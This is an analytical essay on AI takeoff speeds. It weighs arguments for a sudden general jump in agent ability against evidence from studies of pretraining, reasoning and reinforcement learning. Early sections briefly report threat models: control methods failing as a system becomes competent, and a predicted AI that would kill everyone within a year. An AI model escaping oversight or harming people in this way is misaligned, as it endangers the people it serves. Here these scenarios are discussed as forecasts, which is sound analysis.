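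In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects some team to build a system that suddenly works well far outside the conditions of its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this a "sharp left turn". The system would not need training in each field, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He does not assume that the system would improve its own design.

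He expects this because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies to apples and money. Training on almost anything therefore moves a system towards general competence, and once it gets close enough, he thinks it easily gets the rest of the way. Nothing similar moves its goals towards what its developers want, so he worries mainly that methods of controlling weaker systems would fail just as the system becomes generally competent.

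Soares's one historical example is the evolution of humans, who soon far outdid other animals in measures such as flying speed and cargo capacity. AI Impacts' reply, that evolution was not selecting for engineering, applies here too. The proposed mechanism, a pull towards general competence, also explains only where training will end up, not how fast it gets there. Ruan and colleagues measured the main factor behind most test scores. This factor could well consist of such shared lessons, and it has grown smoothly with computing power.

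Soares says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, though he could not say in advance which thresholds. He admits it is inconvenient that most of the early evidence he expects is already in, because people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late. Agents have improved a lot since 2022 without a leap across all fields, which is some evidence against his view, but he could reply that they are not yet close enough to the point where the sharp turn begins.

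His argument covers any sufficiently general AI. A narrower version concerns language models and starts from their odd mistakes. *A Bear Case* contrasts their uneven skills with those of people, who can do a task if they can do a very similar one. Models that solved hard problems also miscounted the letters in a word, or gave the standard answer to a riddle after someone had changed its wording. Perhaps they match each problem to similar ones from training and pay too little attention to the problem itself. If that is the only cause of these errors, fixing it would eliminate them all at once and make agents more reliable in every field.

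This version depends on the failures having a single cause. One type of error has already disappeared in roughly this way. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested no longer repeated the pattern of earlier mistakes, but the test covered only a single, very simple task. Otherwise, newer models have tended to answer particular trick questions correctly but fail on new ones of the same sort, which looks more like gradual repair than the disappearance of a common cause.

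### A method unlike language models

Others expect the missing ingredient to arrive in a different kind of system. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks that language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which made them capable quickly but limits them to roughly what humans already know. He cites the human brain as evidence that something better is possible. The cortex, its outer layer, seems to use much the same learning method throughout, and the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets with that one design, which has hardly changed since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

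Byrnes illustrates the difference with a restaurant. Someone who wants a language model to run one would collect emails and files from successful restaurants and train the model on them, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A person who opens a restaurant learns on the job instead. He expects the future method to learn as people do. Nobody would then need to prepare it for each field, so a jump in ability would be general.

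The jump might also be very fast. *Foom and Doom 1* guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, it would take zero to 30 more person-years of research to reach an AI that outthinks people in essentially every field. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. A team of 300 could do 30 person-years of work in about five weeks if they could divide it perfectly. Byrnes also thinks such a system could train on something like a single gaming graphics chip. If so, the world already has vastly more hardware than the system needs, and developers could scale up the first working version immediately.

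Nearly all of this argument depends on the premise that intelligence has a fairly simple core. One reader objected that a simple algorithm can still take a long time to find and get working. Another pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer match it without doing much better, which suggests that researchers are already near the best method and that most gains come from scale. A third replied that those alternatives may share a limit because they share an approach. Readers also disagreed about whether to look for the missing ingredient in the cortex, since the cortex may do much the same thing as a transformer while other parts of the brain supply what language models lack. In that case, the missing ingredient might be something added to a language model.

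Ruthenis likewise expects a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and believes that by default it would kill everyone within a year. He allows that it might be only a slight change to the design of language models. In that case, whether the jump came from language-model agents would depend partly on what we call a language model. By contrast, we can learn almost nothing from Byrnes's argument about how today's agents will improve, even if it is right.

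### Christiano's reply: worse versions come first

The best-known answer comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his argument that whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still impressive version a little earlier. Christiano therefore expects the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it first doubles within one year. That would be gradual compared with a sudden jump, but a four-year doubling would still be faster than any in history.

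The reply assumes that worse versions come first and that they are nearly as useful as the better ones that follow. People who believe in a missing ingredient mostly reject the second assumption. They compare an AI without the ingredient to a chimpanzee, which can't do engineering even badly. They can also accept both assumptions and still expect a surprise. A weak version might go unnoticed in a laboratory until a company is impressed enough by a somewhat better one to spend a fortune on it, and the outside world would see only the better version.

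That last scenario was more plausible before investors began looking for successors to language models. According to Transformer, Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs recently raised over $1 billion with no plans to earn revenue. David Silver, who used to lead research on reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for a company that has no product. Investors are putting so much money into unproven ideas that a promising prototype is unlikely to go unfunded for long.

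Byrnes concedes that technologies with a lot of profit at stake rarely see breakthroughs that bring large new abilities and could have been made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Only the chain reaction resembles what he predicts for AI, and AI Impacts counts nuclear weapons among the largest jumps it has identified.

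Progress in training language models usually consists of many small gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. At one point, they had cut the time by a factor of 15 with 21 innovations, which affected almost every part of the model and its software. On average, each one shortened the remaining time by about 12%. A developer who found one of them early would have gained a lead of only weeks. But the contest rewards people for improving a known method, so it was very unlikely to produce a wholly different one. It is evidence against a breakthrough within language models, but has little bearing on the successor to them that Byrnes predicts.

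The transformer is a better test, because it was a new design that took over the field. It built on a mechanism called attention, which researchers had introduced for machine translation about three years earlier. Records of how well language models predict text show no clear jump when the transformer arrived in 2017, though progress may have become faster. Machine translation is a partial counterexample, because from 2014 neural networks quickly overtook systems that engineers had built by hand over many years.

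Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay on new paradigms assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never reach AGI, and estimates how long a replacement would take. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. Transformers were nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the same odds apply to 16 years and about five. The rule doesn't account for anything specific to AI, and the essay predicts a shorter wait because the number of researchers is growing so fast.

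The essay argues that a new paradigm would then carry on from wherever language models stopped, at about the same rate. Companies have no reason to risk an unfamiliar method while the current one still improves with scale, but if it stalled, they would try the proposals they already had until one worked. This assumes that a new method would restore the old trend, not exceed it. The essay also points out that companies already have the computers a new method would need, so they would not have to repeat the years of scaling up before ChatGPT. That supports its claim that switching to a new paradigm would cause little delay, but it also supports the case for a jump, because a method that made far better use of the same computers could make as much progress in months as language models made in years.

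So far the leading candidates fit Christiano's pattern. World models, which learn to predict how a scene changes in response to actions, already make video and help to train self-driving cars. The head of one world-model company told Transformer that general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Google's Genie 3 generates worlds that an agent can explore for only a few minutes. To improve such models, developers need first-person video, which is so scarce that some pay people to film themselves doing housework. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. If one of those ideas is already in use in a weak form, researchers can watch it improve. A sudden general jump is more likely if the idea is useless until it is nearly complete, or if it first works on a small scale and then gains enormously from hardware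 that companies already own.

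## The counterargument that language models predict likely text

Many people doubt that language models have much unused ability to release, because pretraining rewards them only for predicting text.

### What pretraining rewards

The probability that a language model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, as *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out. In pretraining, developers look for the parameters that make this product as large as possible for the training text. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood. A product of billions of small numbers is too small for a computer to handle, so the software uses logarithms and minimises a sum, the loss:

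L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(next token | text so far)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the sum runs over every position in the training text. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if that probability was near zero.

Suppose that people continue a certain text with token x with probability q(x), while the model's probability for it is p(x). The average loss at that point has two parts:

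−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

The term −Σ q(x) log q(x) is the entropy of the text. It measures how much people's choices vary, and training cannot reduce it. The remaining term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. It is zero if they match exactly and positive otherwise. The ideal model therefore reproduces the distribution of human text.

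Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and after "The capital of Australia is", half of writers put "Canberra", which is correct, a quarter put "Sydney" and a quarter put "Melbourne". Using base-2 logarithms gives the loss in bits.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the writers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.5 bits |
| Favours Sydney | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.75 bits |
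| Almost always correct | 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.3 bits |

The entropy is 1.5 bits, so no model can have a lower loss than the first. The model that is almost always correct has by far the highest loss, because half of the writers made a mistake to which it gave a very low probability.

Real models are given more context than half a sentence. After several pages of a geography textbook, nearly every writer would put "Canberra", and so would the ideal model. A good prompt can therefore get a model to imitate the most expert writing in its training text.

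### From likely text to gradual progress

The counterargument builds on this result.

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text.
2. The model's abilities therefore depend on what that text contains and how often.
3. Its problem-solving is uneven across subjects and stays near human level.
4. Running the model in a loop adds no new ability.
5. So agents will not make a sudden general jump.

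A careful version of the argument holds that base models approximate the full distribution of human writing, which includes everything people might have written but didn't. Predicting that distribution perfectly would take a model of each author as rich as the author's own mind, and no feasible network could hold so much. Even the best network of realistic size, trained on all existing text with ideal methods, would only approximate the distribution. Today's models fall short of that network because they learn from less text and predict it less well. Better models close these gaps, but they are still approaching human writing, so it would be a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in a straight line to abilities far beyond any person's.

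If a model gets a skill by emulating people, its progress should slow somewhere near the best human performance. This counters a common argument for fast progress, that nothing is special about human level, so an AI that approaches it quickly should pass it just as quickly. The counterargument applies only to skills that come from the training text, such as giving legal advice. A model's skill at picking up patterns comes from the training process and could pass human level without slowing.

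A network also does only a fixed amount of calculation for each token. That is enough to recall and combine much stored knowledge, but it leaves little room for new thinking. For example, even a very strong base model would almost certainly fail to find the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one if it couldn't write out its working. Writing out intermediate steps allows more calculation, and scaffolding can organise those steps. The careful version therefore drops premise 4. It accepts that scaffolding and fine-tuning could take language models well past human level, but expects this to take several years rather than weeks.

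### How success follows frequency

Good evidence supports Premise 2, though much of it comes from older models. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied models whose developers had published all 800 gigabytes of the training text, which let the researchers count how often each number appeared. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, two worked examples and then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. It was right 36% of the time on average, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher with 24 than with 23, although even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the text. Where its average was 88%, the gap between the most frequent and rarest tenths was only 17 points.

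Part of the gap may arise because very common numbers such as 2 and 10 are also easy to multiply by. That explanation works less well for 23 and 24.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for whole collections of text. Each of its 3.4-billion-parameter models learned from 60 billion tokens of one of three web collections. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model whose collection most closely matched the test's word frequencies scored 74%, the next closest 70% and the least close 61%. All three collections contained nearly every word in the test, so missing vocabulary can't explain the difference. However, the makers of the closest-matching collection chose its pages for their educational value, and such pages may simply teach more science.

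McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, predicted such effects from the training goal and then looked for them in five models, including GPT-4, on 11 tasks. Several tasks have one correct answer that a simple procedure will find, so how common the answer is in ordinary text should make no difference. In one, GPT-4 decoded messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

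The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 translated sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy and into a rare version with 23%. McCoy and colleagues compare these weaknesses to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. They claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. In most tests they simply asked for the answer, and they note that more elaborate prompts can raise accuracy substantially.

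A model might do badly on a rare task because it misunderstands the instructions. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) checked for this by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks and adding a simpler question to each, to test whether the model had understood the new rule. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. The simpler question was which number follows a given one in base 9. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero, or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

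GPT-4 usually passed the simpler test but still did much worse under the new rules. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In most tasks, though, the models still beat chance, and those that did better on the familiar version usually did better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

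The effect shrinks as models improve. The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on the reasoning model o1. The model's accuracy at decoding messages still ranged from 47% for the least likely to 92% for the most likely. But in each of five pairs of common and rare tasks, it scored about as well on the rare task as on the common one, whereas every earlier model had shown a large gap on at least some pairs. A gap reappeared when the tasks became harder. For instance, o1 sorted words that all began with "i" better in alphabetical order than in reverse. A rare task can also take a model more work without making it fail. The model used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, although it was right at least 99.9% of the time on both.

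### Step-by-step reasoning on new problems

Success on rare tasks might still come from similar examples somewhere in the training text, which is too large to search by hand. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial data. The models learned two rules for changing a string of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two rules in a row and write out the step in between.

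The models got every step and answer right on combinations of the two rules that they had seen in training. When they were trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, they were completely right only 0.01% of the time, even though their training had covered both rules. When the missing combination was to move the first letter twice, they wrote correct steps but gave the wrong answer. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and sometimes added or dropped letters to make the length four again.

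Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem that relates a model's error on new problems to how much those problems differ from its training data. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, it reads:

error on new problems ≤ error in training + 2BΔ

B is the largest possible error on any one problem, and Δ runs from 0, when the new problems have the same distribution as the training data, to 1, when there is no overlap. The theorem guarantees good performance if Δ is small, but it does not predict failure if Δ is large. At Δ = 1 the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so any error is consistent with the theorem. Evidence that models fail on new problems therefore has to come from the experiments.

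It is uncertain how far those experiments apply to large models. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that the task involves calculation but not reasoning, because it gives a model no chance to choose between approaches or to notice a mistake and go back. He also thinks the models were too small. Most had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, although Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion. The team also gave a question about leap years as an example of a model contradicting its own reasoning. A reporter for The Decoder tried that question on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the article *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, and both answered it correctly. One question proves little, but the result shows how quickly newer models can succeed where a published study reported a failure.

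The training data were also very narrow. A model trained on only three combinations of two rules gets little benefit from learning to combine rules in general, since memorising the three works just as well. Commercial models are trained on far more varied text.

### Whether prediction stops at human level

According to premise 3, a model trained on human text will stay near human level. But in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, such as "8,633: 89, 97". The page's author only had to multiply 89 by 97. To predict the line from left to right, a model must factorise 8,633, and for large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Similarly, researchers write the results section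 of a scientific paper by recording what happened, but a perfect predictor would have to work out the results from the description of the experiment.

People also spend hours writing texts that a model has to predict one token at a time, and they make mistakes in them. To predict exactly which mistakes a certain writer will make, a model needs to understand the writer well and often needs to know the correct answer too. In the example of Australia's capital, the ideal model answers incorrectly half the time, but it could still contain all the information needed to answer correctly.

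Yudkowsky then called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the prediction task is harder than being a human. Several readers rejected this claim. One pointed out that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done, since people also constantly predict what they will see next, but imperfectly. Another said that the training task does not determine what kind of system training produces. Yudkowsky confirmed a narrower reading, that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, and the readers who had objected mostly accepted this.

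The narrower claim is enough to show that premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 1. But the reward for further improvement may be too weak to matter. Lists of prime factors make up a tiny part of the internet, so learning to factorise would barely reduce the average loss. A network also has a limited number of parameters and calculations. In practice, a model may stop improving long before it predicts text as well as possible.

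A model can also outperform the people it learned from even if its training text contains nothing superhuman. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They attribute this to temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100%. At a temperature of 0.25, the 50% for "Canberra" becomes 89%, because the wrong answers split the other 50%. Chess players similarly make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position can be better than any one player's usual choice. But if most writers believed that the capital was Sydney, a low temperature would make the model wrong more often.

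Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and describe two others. In skill selection, a model draws on the source most expert in the question. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer. Using simulated experts, they found that a model's ability to surpass its sources depended on how diverse the training data were. This matters for general problem-solving because a model only as good as the best writer in each field would still have a wider range of skills than anyone alive.

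Models also trained with reinforcement learning solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, so today's systems have passed the supposed limit in at least one field. It is still unclear how far text prediction alone could go.

### Memorised answers and general rules

At least one network has learned the rule behind its training data, although the counterargument also tends to assume that models only store patterns. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny transformer with about 200,000 parameters on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network soon memorised the sums in its training data but failed on the rest for a long time. Then its errors on unseen sums suddenly fell to almost nothing. The team examined the network and found that it was turning each number into a rotation around a circle and combining the rotations, a method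 that works for every sum.

This result contradicts the claim that ability grows only as the data does. The training data stayed the same throughout, and the network's ability to solve new problems still jumped. But the network was thousands of times smaller than a commercial model, and it trained on one simple task with an exact rule.

Other work found something between memorization and a complete rule. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model on move lists from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. The evidence for larger models is less direct. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) further trained Google's PaLM on technical writing, and it then solved about half of a set of hard mathematics problems. They searched the training text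 for the 100 problems it did best on and found none of them. Changing the wording or the numbers did not make the model do worse, which suggests that it had learned methods as well as answers.

Some critics say such results still fall short of reasoning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes a language model as a Markov process, a system whose next state depends only on its present one, and treats "reasoning" as a feature of the output's format. But any computer with a finite memory is a Markov process in this sense, whatever program it runs, so the description sets no useful limit on what the model can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that if a model is a next-token predictor, then a person is, at the same level of description, a predictor of the next sensation, and people can still solve new problems.

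### What a loop adds

AutoGPT's results fit premise 4, because the loop hardly helped GPT-4. Two 2026 studies provide a much better test, because they used the same problems and two of the same models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, first with simple prompts and then in a full agent.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 short programming problems in languages that almost nobody uses. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Another, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub had about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck and 125 labelled as Whitespace. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11% in any of the rare languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and five rounds of error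 messages. No model solved any of the problems in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so the lack of training text is not the only cause of the low scores.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra then gave agents the problems in four of these languages (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). The agents could edit files, run unlimited trial programs and submit up to three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4, which had previously solved at most 11% of the problems in any of these languages, solved 99.7% overall, including all 80 in Whitespace.

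The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing in the unfamiliar language themselves. They ran the generated code and corrected the Python when it failed. Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote one Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a generator whose output was 13 times as long and passed all of them. When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, still well above the five it had solved with prompts and error messages.

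Premise 4 is therefore false as a general statement, because a loop can multiply a strong model's success on unfamiliar work. But the agents succeeded largely by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, which they could do because their training text is full of Python. The problems were also standard exercises, so only the language was new.

Weaker models gained much less from the same opportunity. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 25% overall, and Kimi K2.5 solved 11%. Extra trial runs helped only agents that could already use the feedback. Written advice about generators hardly helped the weaker agents, but with a small library of ready-made Python code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Haiku stayed near the bottom even with the library. A loop therefore seems to help much only when the model is already skilled enough, which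 would explain why it did so little for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Dependence on data and the chance of a jump

The studies of frequency are evidence that a model's ability depends on its training data, but not that it can't go beyond that data. A student's ability also depends on textbooks, but the student may still solve problems that no textbook contains.

Skill doesn't always grow in proportion to the relevant data, so dependence on data doesn't rule out a sudden jump. Nanda's network improved abruptly with no new data. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models that had failed almost completely on a new combination of rules quickly learned it once examples of it made up about 0.015% of their fine-tuning data. The models apparently lacked only a small piece of what they needed. If commercial models have similar gaps, a modest addition to their training could bring a large gain in a particular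 skill.

The supply of data can also change abruptly. Within months, a company can pay experts to write thousands of worked examples for a neglected field, or use a model to generate them. This would usually cause a jump in only one field. A general jump would require new data for many fields at once, or data for a skill they all share, such as recovering from a mistake. More pretraining improves a model in many fields together, but those gains have so far been fairly smooth.

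Outsiders would have trouble predicting a jump of this kind. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so nobody else can tell which skills are missing only a small piece. Tests on familiar work may not reveal a coming jump either. The six agents that Sharma and colleagues compared scored within 7 percentage points of each other on a standard test of software repair, but differed by up to 88 points on the rare languages, where they had to adapt to something new.

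The counterargument is most convincing for work that people rarely write about and that gives slow feedback, such as winning back an unhappy client. Much of what experienced managers know about winning clients back was never written down. If an agent did well at many jobs like this without special training for each, that would be strong evidence that its problem-solving no longer depends closely on what people have written.

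## Whether training by trial and error frees agents from their data

Developers pretrain the models inside the agents of 2025 and 2026 to predict text, then also train them by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. Researchers call this later training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It does not show the model what to write, so the counterargument's first premise, that training rewards a model for matching human text, describes only part of how these models are trained. The rest of the argument might still hold if trial and error only brings out abilities that the model had already learned from text.

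### Attempt, check, reward, update

Suppose the problem is to multiply 17 by 24. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each with its own working. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. A checking program, called a verifier, then compares each final answer with 408. For a programming problem, it would run the code against tests. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats.

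In a common version of the method, an attempt's weight depends on how it compares with the rest of its group. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The parameters then move in the direction

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p_θ(attempt i | problem)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, and the ∇ term is the direction that increases the probability of attempt i fastest. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Trial and error therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and pretraining produces one.

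The goal of training by trial and error is the highest average reward, which can conflict with matching text. In the Australian capital example, the ideal text predictor would earn an average reward of only 0.5 because it copies the writers' mistakes. The model that almost always answered "Canberra" had the worst loss when predicting text, but it would earn an average reward of 0.98.

Training by trial and error requires problems and a way to check answers, but not worked solutions. The essay *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* argues that this is why such training can beat imitation. Copying people's successes helps a model get started, but a model has different strengths from a person and uses them best by learning from its own attempts.

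### Success over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known challenge to this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

On a hypothetical test with only two problems, the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

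| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Someone who allows one attempt will think the training was a great success. Someone who allows a hundred will think it did harm.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by trial and error on mathematics. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every test. On the Minerva test, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Programming problems and problems with pictures gave similar results.

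The trained models' solutions also did not look new. On a hard school mathematics contest, the base model could solve nearly every problem that one of the trained models could. Yue and colleagues took the trained model's solutions to two of the problems and found that the base model had a high probability of writing them. They concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding any. In one training run, first-attempt success rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell.

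With that many attempts, a model could hit on the right number by luck. The researchers therefore took the 25 hardest problems the base model had solved from a set of school word problems and read its reasoning. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had correct reasoning as well as the correct answer.

The same study did find one method that widened a model's range. In distillation, developers fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one, and a model trained this way beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. This supports the data argument, since the new ability came from new text.

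### Whether the training adds anything

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the falling scores. Suppose a model gets one of its eight training attempts at a problem right, which suggests a success rate of about one in eight. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is then almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still makes the model favour its usual solutions, so the model can stop solving problems that it used to solve only occasionally. Most of the training goes to problems where pass@256 is already this high. In the paper's own run, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised first-attempt success on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

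The total can therefore fall even when the model solves new problems. Early in the training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, although a larger number of problems went from solvable to unsolved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their rule subtracts a point for a wrong attempt instead of giving zero, so the model could still learn what to avoid from these problems.

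But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a one in a thousand chance of success per attempt would have a 77% chance of failing all 256. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts. No model's chance is exactly zero, so the difference between creating an ability and bringing out an existing one is a matter of degree.

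For agents, that difference of degree can be very large. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and a base model picks the right action half the time. It will finish the job about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 97% per step, it will finish 54% of the time. The base model could already take each of those actions, but it would have needed too many attempts to finish the job in practice. Yue and colleagues tested single problems, and they suggest that the lack of many-step interaction with an environment may be one reason the training added so little.

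Two later papers mostly support them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines how training can destroy a model's ability to solve problems it gets right only with repeated attempts. It proposes a way to protect that ability, but the method doesn't find kinds of solution that the base model lacks. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. First-attempt success rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and success within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the 94.5% starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge.

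Their figures also show that the share of problems the model never solved fell from 5.5% to 3.1%, so its range grew slightly, while the range of Yue and colleagues' models shrank. Bangera and Gupta then tested whether the model's internal activity gave a clearer signal of planted reasoning mistakes as training went on, and it didn't. But training had improved first-attempt success by only 3.3 points, so there was little change to find.

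On the other side, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is plausible, because learning to solve easier problems could let the model sometimes solve slightly harder ones, and it could then learn from those successes.

The experiments with clear results used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and fairly little reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more of it would change their conclusion. On this evidence, a short course of reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. This evidence is much weaker for the leading companies' models, which have had far more of this training.

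### Unsolved problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is a good test of the data argument, because its solution can't be in the training text. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes several that AI solved that year. In May an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In October it released more than 700 results at once.

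On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

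Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes one of several independent checks of the proof. All 175,187 files passed, a separately written second checking program found no errors, and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

Claude built on earlier work, and the proof relies on a large body of published results. Mathematicians had long ago proved a related statement in which certain functions take the place of whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, uses an expression with repeated zeros at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge chose where to look for one, guided by ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and Claude then did most of the rest. It suggested producing the repetition by linking many copies of a known construction, the theta lift, into a chain. For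 a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links.

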